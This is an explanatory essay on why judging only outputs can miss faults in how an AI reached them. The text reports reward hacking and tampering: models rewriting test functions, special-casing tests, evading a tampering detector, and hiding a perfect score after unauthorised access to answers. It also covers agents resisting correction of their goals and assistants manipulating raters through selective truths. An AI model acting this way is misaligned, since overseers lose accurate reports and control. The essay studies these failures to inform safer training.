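# Process-Level and Object-Level Feedback: Why Some Errors Show Only in How an Answer Was Reached

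## Judging an answer and judging how it was reached

Developers train AI systems largely through feedback. A system produces something, a person or a program judges it, and training adjusts the system so that its outputs get better judgements. Object-level feedback judges only the output, which may be an answer, an action or the result of an action. Process-level feedback judges how the system reached that output. The two usually agree, because sound methods tend to give good answers. The hard cases are those in which a bad method gives a good answer, and a small literature in AI safety is about which of these cases someone could ever catch by judging answers alone.

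The problem is older than AI. A study might conclude that iron tablets reduce tiredness in people who are short of iron, and doctors would agree. But if the researchers gave tablets to everyone, had no comparison group, and asked only the people who finished the course how they felt, a reader who checked the method would reject the study, because the same procedure could easily have found a benefit in sugar pills. Checking only the conclusion against other research would not reveal this fault. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (April 2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit, has a checklist for evaluating studies of iron supplements that does not include whether the conclusion is right. It covers whether the study looked at similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or a pooled analysis of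 such trials, and whether the risk of bias is tolerable.

In AI, the judging often takes the form of reinforcement learning (RL). A model, now usually a large neural network, tries an answer or an action. An overseer, the person or system doing the judging, gives the attempt a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters to make whatever the model did before a high reward more likely, without any record of why the output was good.

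Feedback on an answer can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a chatbot earns a high reward for an answer that is true, confident and a little flattering. The reward fits "true answers score well", but it also fits "confident answers score well" and "answers this person likes score well". Each of these is a hypothesis, meaning a candidate account, inside a learning system, of what its feedback means and what will earn more of it. Some theoretical learners hold an explicit list of hypotheses with a probability on each. In a neural network, which has no such list, "hypothesis" is shorthand for whatever pattern of computation ends up driving the behaviour.

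### Where the distinction comes from

The terms object-level and process-level feedback come from *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda that the AI safety theorist Abram Demski posted in November 2020. Demski wanted to know how a machine could learn what people mean by "should" when every source of instruction, from labelled examples to stated rules, is sometimes wrong. People can often say what is wrong with a method even when they have no complaint about its answers, and he wanted a machine that could learn from such criticism. His follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, describes process-level feedback as telling a system that particular patterns of thinking are good or bad without having to translate that judgment into consequences.

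In the simplest version, the judge evaluates hypotheses directly. An ordinary learner drops a hypothesis when data contradict it, but Demski's judge could also reject one that had predicted every past reward, because it was the wrong sort of hypothesis. Demski named two errors that he thought object-level feedback could not remove: wireheading, in which a system pursues control of the reward signal instead of the task, and manipulation, in which it influences the overseer by illegitimate means to get a favorable verdict. When a reader asked for a source, Demski said he had looked for one and found none, so the claim rests on his own reasoning.

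Seventeen months later, Ought drew the line in a different place. It defined process-based systems as resting on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps", and outcome-based systems as those trained end to end on their final results. Ought treats these as two ends of a spectrum. An adviser for business decisions would be at the outcome end if its developers trained it on the returns from its decisions, and at the process end if they trained it to imitate decisions that looked good to a human supervisor in advance. Part of the appeal of process-based systems is safety, since a system gains little by gaming outcome measures if its reward does not depend on them.

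Demski wants feedback to reach the hypotheses inside a learner, however strange they are, while Ought wants developers to build the system from steps a person can follow, so that less of what it does is hidden. Ought's example of the difficulty is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data. One of its components looks like a model of the game, but because training tuned all the components together for reward, that component may not represent anything a person would recognise.

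### What "process" can mean

Researchers use "process" to mean different things, and someone who judges one of them may see nothing of the others. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which reported that supervising the process worked better than supervising the outcome, the process is the lines of a worked solution. In *ToolComp* (2025), which applies the idea to agents (AI systems that act through other software), it is a series of calls to external tools. Other researchers mean the chain of thought, the text in which a language model reasons before it answers or acts. Demski means the computation itself, which in a neural network is numerical activity that people can read only in part, using interpretability methods.

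| What counts as the process | What the judge examines | Where this is the thing to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | The lines of a solution | Correct mathematical answers with faulty steps |
| Sequence of actions | What an agent does, or proposes to do, one action at a time | Agents that write their own tests |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text before the answer | Coding agents that cheat to pass |
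| Internal computation | Network activity, or the hypotheses inside a learner | Wireheading; manipulation; good behaviour that depends on suspecting a test; learners that accept feedback on their own reasoning |

The rows overlap more than they appear to. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), called the term "almost a shell game". His example is an AI whose task is to find a cheaper design for lidar, the laser sensor on self-driving cars. It thinks, prints "Step 1 is to list the different technical approaches", thinks again and prints the next step. The printouts together show a process, but each one is also the outcome of thinking that nobody watched, which could have been about escaping onto the internet. One version of process-based supervision that Byrnes discusses allows an AI to brainstorm unseen for five hours before proposing a single email, as long as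 it has no contact with the outside world during that time.

Whether feedback is object-level or process-level therefore depends on what is being judged. A grader who marks every line of a proof gives process-level feedback on the proof, but object-level feedback on the computation that produced each line. Asking for more lines reveals more of the process, but some of it stays hidden until the grader can read the computation itself.

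### How an error gets past a judge of answers

An answer can be right by luck, or by a shortcut that amounts to luck. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for such answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed", then proposed a candidate and checked it. The researchers' automatic judge attributed between 8.2 and 44.1 percent of correct answers, depending on the model, to searching, enumerating or guessing instead of the derivation the problem called for. The judge is only a rough measure. On 300 solutions that experts with doctorates had also labelled, it caught 61 percent of the shortcuts, and the same figures imply that the experts found no shortcut in about a third of the solutions it flagged.

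Some of these verdicts are also debatable, because whether a process is faulty depends on what the judge wants from it. One problem was to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root, searched the numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until a set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a failure because the problem was a test of number theory. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching set must be correct, and someone who only wanted the primes would have no complaint.

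The judge can also be corrupt, which is worse than being mistaken. Demski remarks that his own feedback might be worse right before lunch; a learner with enough data could discover that and discount it. Corruption is harder to correct for because the system being judged influences the verdict. If the researchers who ran the iron study had paid the referee, an editor could learn nothing about the tablets from his approval, however many times he gave it. Ought mentions compromised sensors and corrupted institutions as ways a capable system might raise its scores.

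A good computation and a bad one can give the same outputs on every input that anyone judges, yet differ on other inputs. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives a small, clear example. The researchers trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on mathematics problems that included a hint in the prompt. The model learned to copy the hint, and with the hint present it earned more reward than a model trained without one. It failed when the researchers removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one.

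### The objection from identical outputs

One might object that if the copying model and an honest one return the same numbers, a user has no reason to care how they got them.

But the outputs are identical only where somebody has given feedback. A user with a new problem and no hint would see the difference at once. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* (2025) makes the same argument about motives, and a later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, spells it out. A system might behave well in training because it ultimately pursues high reward, because it wants to be deployed so that it can work towards some long-term goal of its own, or because it has picked up a bundle of habits that happen to score well. If one way of behaving earns the most reward, training pushes all three kinds of system towards it. Once deployed, the system with the long-term goal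 could start disabling its monitors, whereas the one with a bundle of habits is unlikely to develop a competent plan for anything so unfamiliar. This is theory, and the post acknowledges that it leaves out what a system might come to want by reflecting on its own goals, but the copied hints show the same pattern in a real model.

The objection holds for two computations that agree on every input the system will ever meet, but nobody can establish such agreement from the outputs so far.

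Rewarding an output can also change the process behind it in ways the output does not show. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the test cases was wrong. They prompted the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, which means writing code that returns the expected value for one particular input. The model special-cased 28 percent of the time. The researchers threw out every solution that cheated, kept 146 honest ones, and trained the model on those without that prompt. Afterwards, the model cheated more on the same kind of problem than it had before training.

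The researchers' explanation is that training reinforced the dishonest reasoning that came with the honest code. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. The evidence has gaps. GPT-4.1, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less after training on the same data, though still more than when the urging prompt stayed in. The researchers also had not tried the obvious control, training on the code without the reasoning, and the result covers only one coding task and a multiple-choice variant of it. Still, a judge who saw only the outputs would have approved every final answer in the training set.

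### What more judging could fix

More or better object-level feedback would expose some of these errors. Such feedback misses an error in practice if further correct judgements, on inputs that somebody could actually supply, would expose it, and in principle if no such judgements would. Lucky guesses are missed only in practice. A student who guesses among four options gets one question right a quarter of the time, but gets ten in a row right only about once in a million attempts.

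*The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives the condition for detecting a single bad step when a learner sees everything a system does but receives a verdict only on the final result. Any test for the fault has to rely on the difference between the spread of results when the step is correct and the spread when it is faulty. The learner needs many trials if the two spreads differ only slightly, and no number of trials will help if they are identical.

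Where the difference exists, judging outcomes can go surprisingly far. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a task of H steps in which each step has a true reward and the learner sees only the total. The learner looks for the step rewards that best reproduce the totals. It can then estimate the value of any new way of behaving, and with high probability the error of that estimate is at most of the order of

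H^(3/2) × √( C × log(N/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of judged runs, N the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage and is the largest ratio, across every pair of situation and action, of how often the new behaviour reaches that pair to how often the judged runs did. Judging each step separately therefore reduces the data needed only by a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between the two methods in experiments probably comes from weak algorithms rather than too little information in the outcomes.

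*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses information theory to reach a compatible conclusion. A model rewarded only for correctly predicting whether a solution succeeds must track which steps are valid, provided that success depends tightly on the steps and no surface feature of the solution reveals the result.

Errors can go undetected when the theorem's assumptions fail. The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of what a judge of steps would have awarded, but a check of the final answer gives a lucky guess full marks. It also assumes coverage, which fails when the system does something in use that it never did in a judged run. C is then infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing. The researchers could easily test the hint-copying model by removing the hint and seeing how it answered. But judging answers cannot reveal this kind of error, even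 in principle, if nobody can produce the input that would expose it before it matters, as with a real opportunity to seize control, or if the model can recognise an imitation of that input.

The theorem also requires true rewards, which a corrupt judge does not supply. More feedback from that judge makes things worse, since each reward strengthens whatever behavior influenced the judge. A second, independent judge might expose the false rewards, but only if the system cannot influence that judge too. A system that controls the reward signal itself bypasses every judge, because all their verdicts reach the training algorithm through that signal.

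## Wireheading and the limits of reward

A reward has to reach the training algorithm by some physical route. A person presses a button or a program computes a score, and a wire or a file carries the number to the algorithm. A system that wireheads tampers with some part of that route instead of doing its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) includes among its examples a 1954 experiment on rats by Olds and Milner. They put an electrode into the brain's pleasure centre, and the rats kept pressing the button that stimulated it, even forgetting to eat and sleep.

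Demski thinks that AI systems might do the same, and that rewards alone cannot train the tendency out of them. He gave a short version of the argument, about a reward button, to the reader who asked for a source under *Learning Normativity*. He gave a more general version in an exchange with Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, and returned to it in 2024, when he proposed a learner that accepts feedback on every part of itself. The argument has six steps.

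1. The learner chooses actions by predicting how much reward each will bring, and it predicts with hypotheses about where reward comes from.
2. Its only feedback is reward, so a hypothesis gains or loses credibility only by predicting rewards well or badly.
3. Every reward, deserved or not, comes out of the physical mechanism.
4. A hypothesis that locates reward in the mechanism (the button hypothesis) therefore predicts rewards at least as well as one that locates it in the task (the task hypothesis), if the two are otherwise equally competent.
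5. So no series of rewards can favour the task hypothesis over the button hypothesis.
6. A learner that plans with the button hypothesis, and can reach the button, will press it.

Demski's comment was about model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns an explicit model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. Step 1 describes such a system, but not every system trained with rewards works this way.

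### A thousand rewards, five of them mistaken

Suppose a cleaning robot that can see its reward button has received 1,000 rewards. Its supervisor gave five of them by mistake, pressing the button when the floor was still dirty. Both hypotheses give each of the 995 deserved rewards a probability of 0.99. For the five mistaken ones, the button hypothesis again gives 0.99, because the supervisor did press the button, while the task hypothesis gives 0.01. Each mistake favours the button hypothesis by 99 to 1, and the five together favour it by

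(0.99 / 0.01)^5 = 99^5 ≈ 9.5 billion to one

If the robot initially thought the task hypothesis was a million times more likely than the button hypothesis, it now thinks the button hypothesis is about 9,500 times more likely. Three mistakes would have made the two about equally likely. The 995 deserved rewards make no difference, and another million like them wouldn't either, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

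Better feedback would help up to a point. A supervisor who never made a mistake would supply no evidence for the button hypothesis, so the task hypothesis would keep its million-to-one lead, but only because the robot began with that lead. If the robot ever pressed the button itself, it would receive another reward that only the button hypothesis had predicted.

The task hypothesis in this example is also naive. A more careful one might be that reward follows a clean floor, except that the supervisor overlooks dirt under the table in the evening. If it described all five mistakes correctly, it would give each of the 1,000 rewards a probability of 0.99, as the button hypothesis does. The evidence would then favour neither, and the robot's preference would depend on its prior. Theoretical learners usually have a prior that favours simplicity. In a common version, each extra bit of description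 halves a hypothesis's weight, so using twenty bits to describe the supervisor's habits would reduce the weight by a factor of about a million. The button hypothesis must also describe a piece of hardware, and nobody can say in general which of the two descriptions is shorter.

Step 4 still holds, but it is less alarming if the hypothesis the designers wanted fits the rewards as well as its rival than if it fits them worse. The robot may well keep the hypothesis they wanted, but they cannot ensure this by giving it more rewards, or tell from its rewards whether it has done so.

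An overseer who could see the hypotheses could instead lower the weight of the button hypothesis directly, as Demski recommends. In the example, cutting that weight by a factor of 10,000 would put the task hypothesis narrowly ahead again. But the naive version of the task hypothesis would fall behind at the next mistaken reward unless the overseer had ruled out the button hypothesis entirely.

The discussion so far treats the robot as an ideal Bayesian reasoner. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) describe a loose correspondence with neural networks, in which a network's possible settings act as hypotheses and its tendency to settle into some of them more readily than others acts as a prior. But they warn against reading too much into Bayesian results for practical systems, because networks update imperfectly on new data.

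### Punishing the tampering one catches

Giving the robot a large negative reward whenever someone catches it at the button may not stop it from tampering, because the penalty also arrives through the reward mechanism. The robot could learn from the penalty that touching the button is wrong, or only that touching it while the supervisor is watching lowers the reading. If it learns the second, it is still free to try when nobody is there.

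Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tried this remedy in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor encodes the reward, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. An agent trained with standard reinforcement learning tampered with the blocks in 78 percent of episodes and collected almost no apples.

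The researchers then trained a neural network to detect tampering. It detected every episode in which a held-out agent tampered. They trained a new agent with a penalty that grew with the detector's estimate of the probability of tampering, and ended the episode whenever that estimate passed one half. The new agent still tampered in 84 percent of episodes. It learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode. The difference between 78 and 84 percent means little, since standard agents varied by about 20 percent from run to run, but the penalty clearly did not solve the problem.

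The same penalty worked when tampering earned no extra reward. An agent that received its true rewards directly, rather than through the blocks, still disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, and the penalty reduced this to 2 percent. So the detector was good enough to discourage accidental tampering, but not to stop an agent that was rewarded in training for getting past it.

Uesato and colleagues accept that a detector that never missed tampering would be sufficient, but they describe how an imperfect one could mislead its developers. It might catch tampering early in training and then stop reporting any. The developers would conclude that the agent had stopped tampering, when it had found a way around the detector. Demski adds that a system trained on examples of tampered circuits has learned nothing from them about manipulating the person who gives the rewards.

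### Turner's objection

Turner disagrees with the argument's first step. In his view, reward is an event that strengthens whatever computation came just before it, not something a trained system predicts or wants. A system rewarded for making diamonds may end up with a drive to make diamonds and no concept of reward, in which case it has no reason to care about a reward button. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can reliably take high-reward actions without representing the concept of reward, citing a 2022 work by Turner.

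Turner therefore thinks part of the wireheading literature starts from a mistake. One of his examples is *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), which states that reinforcement learning agents have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. The paper proposes an agent that uses reward as evidence about a utility function, with a constraint on its actions to remove the incentive. Turner would rather ask which rewards, given in which order, produce good values.

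Demski conceded that it is not true by definition that reinforcement learners seek control of their reward, and that people who explain wireheading that way are wrong. But he maintained that reward cannot penalise a system that has made the mistake more than one that has not.

Turner replied that timing could make up for this. Suppose a system comes to care about diamonds before it knows anything about its training. By the time it learns what reward is, its drive to make diamonds already earns the rewards, so training is unlikely to build a second drive for reward itself. In an extreme case, the system discovers how it is trained and sets its own learning rate to zero, after which no reward can change it.

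Demski disagreed, with low confidence. He thought that in large neural networks, a piece of training data has much the same effect whether it comes early or late, as if all the hypotheses were there from the start. He allowed that this might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning, and that fixing some values early might prevent some failures.

Turner's account offers another reason why a system might turn out well, though it does not make the task hypothesis any better at predicting rewards. This reason depends on what the system was like before it could understand its rewards, so the starting point matters here as it did for the robot with tied hypotheses. The objection is strongest against step 6, because a system with no model of reward cannot plan to seize it. Whether capable models continue to lack such a model when developers keep training them on rewards is an empirical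 question.

### Judging the future by today's standards

Another reply keeps the planning agent but changes what it plans for. A standard reinforcement learner chooses actions by predicting the number its reward box will output after each one. It could instead use its current box to score possible futures, and choose the action that leads to the highest-scoring future. The current box would give no credit to a future in which the floor is dirty and the box has been rewired. Daniel Dewey proposed such agents in 2011 and called them observation-utility maximisers.

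In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard explains a similar design using his own motives as an example. He avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife, which he values now.

Designers rarely have the right utility function to give an agent. Dewey proposed giving the agent a probability distribution over utility functions, which it updates as it acts and observes. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that must deliver a sandwich to its owner's home or office. Under the drone's current utility function, both places are equally good, so even a plan that would get the sandwich to the right place seems to have no benefit. The drone has to judge each plan by the utility function it would have after carrying out that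 plan.

According to the post, Dewey's agent does not wirehead in the traditional sense, because the updates are an abstract process, not a physical one that the agent could interfere with. A rule fixed in advance, rather than the agent's preference for a utility function that is easy to satisfy, determines which utility functions become more likely after any given history.

The agent's behavior then depends on its rule for interpreting feedback. If the rule treats each press of a button as evidence that whatever came before was valuable, an agent that presses the button itself gains evidence that pressing buttons is valuable. Demski calls it the easy problem of wireheading to keep an agent pursuing a utility function we already have. The hard problem is to make the agent pursue what a person wants when it has only the person's feedback. After his 2024 argument, a reader asked whether observation-utility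 agents might solve both wireheading and manipulation. They solve the easy problem, but to solve the hard one they must start with a correct rule for interpreting feedback, which rewards cannot supply.

### Tracing the routes to reward

Everitt and colleagues showed how to tell from a diagram which designs give an agent a reason to tamper. A causal influence diagram has squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximise and circles for everything else. Solid arrows stand for causal influence, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so raises the reward it observes. To pass the graphical test for this, called an instrumental control incentive, the thing must lie on a directed path from a decision to a reward.

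Let S₂ be the state of the world after the agent's first action, A₁, and let Θ₂ be the setting of its reward function at that time. The next reward, R₂, depends on both, so the action can influence it by two routes:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

Designers want the agent to earn reward by the first route, by changing the world. The second is tampering.

A missing path proves that the agent has no such incentive, but a path shows only that it might have one, because an arrow means only that one variable can influence another. The diagrams also describe the objective that designers set. Everitt and colleagues leave aside the problem of a trained model that pursues a different objective. Turner's objection is about what training puts inside a network, so a diagram cannot settle it.

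A small grid world illustrates the paths. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially and wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares hold the reward settings for rocks and diamonds, and the agent can switch either setting between −1 and +1 by stepping on its square.

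| Design | How the agent judges a future | What the best such agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | By whatever reward function is in force at the time | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, allowing for later changes | By today's function, knowing that a different one may guide its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
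| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | By today's function, as if that function would guide all its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | By its best estimate of what the user intends | Goes to the user at once if it knows the correction is trustworthy, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | By the function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Works out that this function rewards diamonds, and collects them |

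The two designs that use the current reward function are closely related to Dewey's agent. At time k, the agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), which applies the present function to all future states, rather than the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), which applies the function in place at each time t. This removes the incentive to tamper for higher readings. But an agent that anticipates later changes to the function has a new reason to interfere. A corrected function would make its future self stop collecting rocks, so it protects its mistaken goal from the user. The agent that ignores later changes has no such reason, because its diagram has no path through the future reward function to any reward it cares about.

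These results assume, among other things, that the reward function is private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the function, the agent might want to alter it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Direct learning comes closest to the hard problem and faces the same obstacle as Demski's robot. The agent never observes the function the user intends, so it cannot learn from its own data how the user's feedback relates to that function. The designer has to specify the relation in advance. One proposal is to assume that the user pursues the task more or less rationally, but that assumption does not hold for feedback the agent has corrupted.

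### Asking about one action and taking another

Another kind of remedy leaves the agent's objective alone and changes how the overseer's feedback reaches it. Uesato and colleagues start from approval, the overseer's estimate of how good an action is, made before the result is known. If the overseer scored every action before the agent carried it out, no action could corrupt its own score, but someone would have to supervise the agent throughout and score each action.

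Their method, decoupled approval, has a similar effect without the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and asks the overseer about the other. The overseer's answer changes only the probability of the action the agent asked about. If the action it carries out tampers with the feedback, the inflated score goes to the other action, which is no more likely than usual to be tampering.

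Suppose a robot can clean or tamper. Its overseer's approval is 1 for cleaning and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to the next score the robot receives. Under standard training, cleaning scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the robot learns to tamper. Now suppose the robot uses decoupled approval and currently picks each action half the time. Tampering raises the average score by 5, whichever action the overseer was asked about. The robot therefore receives an average of 6 when it asks about cleaning and 5 when it asks about tampering. Both averages are 5 too high, but cleaning still scores 1 more than tampering.

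The proof generalises this. Write δ(s,k) for the approval of the queried action k in situation s, c for the corruption, and π(k|s) for the probability that the policy picks k. The average adjustment to the policy is then

E[(δ(s,k) + c) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s,k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

The corruption forms a separate term because it depends on the action taken, which is independent of the action queried. The last factor in that term is zero because probabilities add up to one, so a policy cannot make every action more likely at once. This leaves only the adjustment that uncorrupted feedback would have produced.

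In REALab, the results for one apple-collecting task were as follows. Return is the agent's true score, whatever the blocks read.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
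| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards delivered directly | 6% | 14.8 |

With both Q-learning and policy gradient, two standard families of training algorithm, plain approval accounted for most of the improvement. An agent that cares only about the approval of its next action has no reason to seek out chances to tamper, and these agents disturbed the blocks only when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by half or more. With policy gradient, it fell to 6 percent, the rate at which an agent with nothing to gain disturbed the blocks.

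Approval is a judgement on an action, so this is object-level feedback, and it removed nearly all the tampering without anyone looking inside the agent. Demski's claim that object-level feedback cannot eliminate wireheading is therefore too strong if it is about behaviour in a given environment. But the experiment favoured the method, because the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards and so was accurate and easy to obtain. A human overseer would have to imagine the consequences of actions that the agent never took.

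The proof also assumes that tampering raises every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations, because some actions, which they call self-aggrandising, raise the feedback only on questions about themselves. If the robot's tampering added 10 only to questions about tampering, those questions would get an average score of 5 while questions about cleaning would get 1, so the robot would learn to tamper. A system that persuaded its overseer to approve of persuasion would be doing something like this.

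Even where the assumption holds, decoupled approval removes the incentive to tamper but does not disprove the button hypothesis. An agent that believed approval was just the distance between two blocks would have predicted every reading correctly. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent trained with such safeguards might still tamper in new situations.

### Reward and tampering in language models

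Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how far a language model follows its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise. If the model was influenced by neither the grader's preferences nor the leadership's, the two copies would break the promise about equally often.

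The researchers applied the test to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The training run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The researchers also used 14 coding evaluations involving harmless preferences, such as which style of loop to write. In these evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose over training, while choices between two authorities that were not graders changed comparatively little.

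This is evidence against the more hopeful reading of Turner's view, at least for models like o3, because continued training on rewards made the model more sensitive to what it thought was being rewarded. But Turner's favourable case begins with a system that has no information about its training, and a language model has usually been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. The trend was also stronger on some evaluations than on others, and following a grader's preferences is very different from seizing control of the grader.

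Højmark and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Demski about the remedy. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its grader earns high reward, so training cannot penalise the strategy behind its answers. Their test can still detect reward-seeking from outputs alone, because the experimenters can change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Better judgements of the original model's answers would not have revealed this.

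Some models have done more than guess what a grader wants. In one transcript from a late o3 checkpoint, which the researchers say they cherry-picked, the user asks for an odd number, but stray metadata reveals that the grader rewards even ones, and the model disregards the user. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic system card for Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That model was already avoiding a suspiciously good score, so a penalty for such scores would have taught it nothing new.

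Researchers can produce outright tampering by making it easy. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a paper on reducing reward hacking, uses a test bed in which a coding model has write access to its own evaluator, and describes models that rewrite the test function, replacing its checks with print statements that always pass. Few developers would grant such access on purpose, but some training methods let a model help grade itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points to Constitutional AI, in which a model's criticism of its own answers becomes training data. Such a model could learn phrasings that raise its scores without improving its work, which would be much harder to notice than a robot pressing its own reward button.

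The best-known test of whether a model would progress to tampering unprompted is a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues. They trained language models on a series of environments that rewarded gaming, from simple sycophancy to more sophisticated tricks such as altering a checklist. They then gave the models a chance to rewrite their own reward function, which training had never taught them to do. Some did, in fewer than one percent of attempts. Neither retraining the models not to exploit the earlier environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, considers this experiment alongside a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues of reasoning models that game their tasks, and finds a consistent but weak positive signal. It cautions that the two studies measured related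 but distinct things, and that the artificial conditions of Denison's curriculum may not arise naturally. The failed retraining is what one would expect from Demski's argument, but another possible explanation is that the behaviour was too rare for the models to be corrected for it often enough.

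## Manipulation of the person who gives the feedback

When a person supplies the reward, a system can raise it by influencing that person, without touching any machinery. Demski traces this behaviour to the hypothesis, described in his comments under *Learning Normativity*, that human values are precisely what human feedback indicates. Under this hypothesis, approval counts however the system obtained it, so a five-star rating shows what a person wanted even if the assistant got it through flattery. Demski considers the hypothesis mistaken but predictively accurate, so he thinks ratings cannot get rid of it.

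The designers would prefer the assistant to learn that ratings usually follow what people value, but that flattery inflates them. This hypothesis and the feedback hypothesis both predict the five stars, so they are tied, like the cleaning robot's two hypotheses about its button. They stay tied even if the user notices the flattery the next day and changes the rating to one star. That complaint is feedback too, and both hypotheses can predict that flattery earns a bad rating once somebody notices it. An assistant that plans with the designers' hypothesis then stops flattering people, while one that plans with the feedback hypothesis flatters them more carefully to avoid being noticed.

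The robot never needs to touch its button, so its designers could lock the button away. But an assistant has to influence people to be useful. Telling a user a fact she did not know may change both her mind and her rating, so a ban on influence would also ban good advice.

Demski proposes that people give feedback against the feedback hypothesis itself, in favour of hypotheses under which manipulation can corrupt a verdict. The learner would then need some idea of which feedback is legitimate, and people cannot teach it this without a view of what manipulation is.

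### One true sentence, two reasons for saying it

Suppose Ann and Ben each ask an assistant whether to repair or replace a broken twelve-year-old boiler. Ann has a quote for an expensive repair but does not know how long boilers last. Ben is hoping for an excuse to buy a new boiler and does not know that his only needs a cheap valve. The assistant can tell each of them one thing, and everything it might say is true.

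| User | What the assistant could say | Help with the decision (out of 10) | Predicted rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Boilers like this usually last about fifteen years | 9 | 4.7 |
| Ann | Repairs usually come with a one-year guarantee | 3 | 4.2 |
| Ben | Boilers like this usually last about fifteen years | 3 | 4.8 |
| Ben | The fault is a valve that costs $80 | 9 | 3.9 |

An assistant that chooses the most helpful sentence and one that chooses the sentence with the highest predicted rating both tell Ann how long boilers last. She hears the same words and gives the same rating either way, so even a boiler expert couldn't tell from the conversation which assistant she was using.

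Ben's conversation does distinguish the two assistants, because only the helpful one mentions the valve. But Ben gives 4.8 to the assistant that withheld this information, and training on that rating makes the omission more likely. A heating engineer who knew about the valve would rate the answer lower, while a reviewer with only the transcript would see a true statement and a satisfied customer.

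Better object-level feedback could therefore expose the second assistant, if the judge knows what that assistant left out. Such feedback becomes harder to give as assistants come to know more than their judges. The engineer's marks are also feedback, and an assistant that had learned to predict them would mention the valve whenever it expected an engineer to check.

### Means, effect or intent

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and it matters here because some answers make manipulation visible in outputs and others do not.

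If manipulation is defined by its means, it consists of methods that bypass a person's reasoning, such as lying, flattery or playing on someone's fears. A judge who knows the facts can find many of these in a transcript. But the sentence about how long boilers last is true and relevant, so it contains no such method. Leaving out the valve could itself count as a manipulative method, but to recognize it, the judge would need to know about the valve, as the engineer did.

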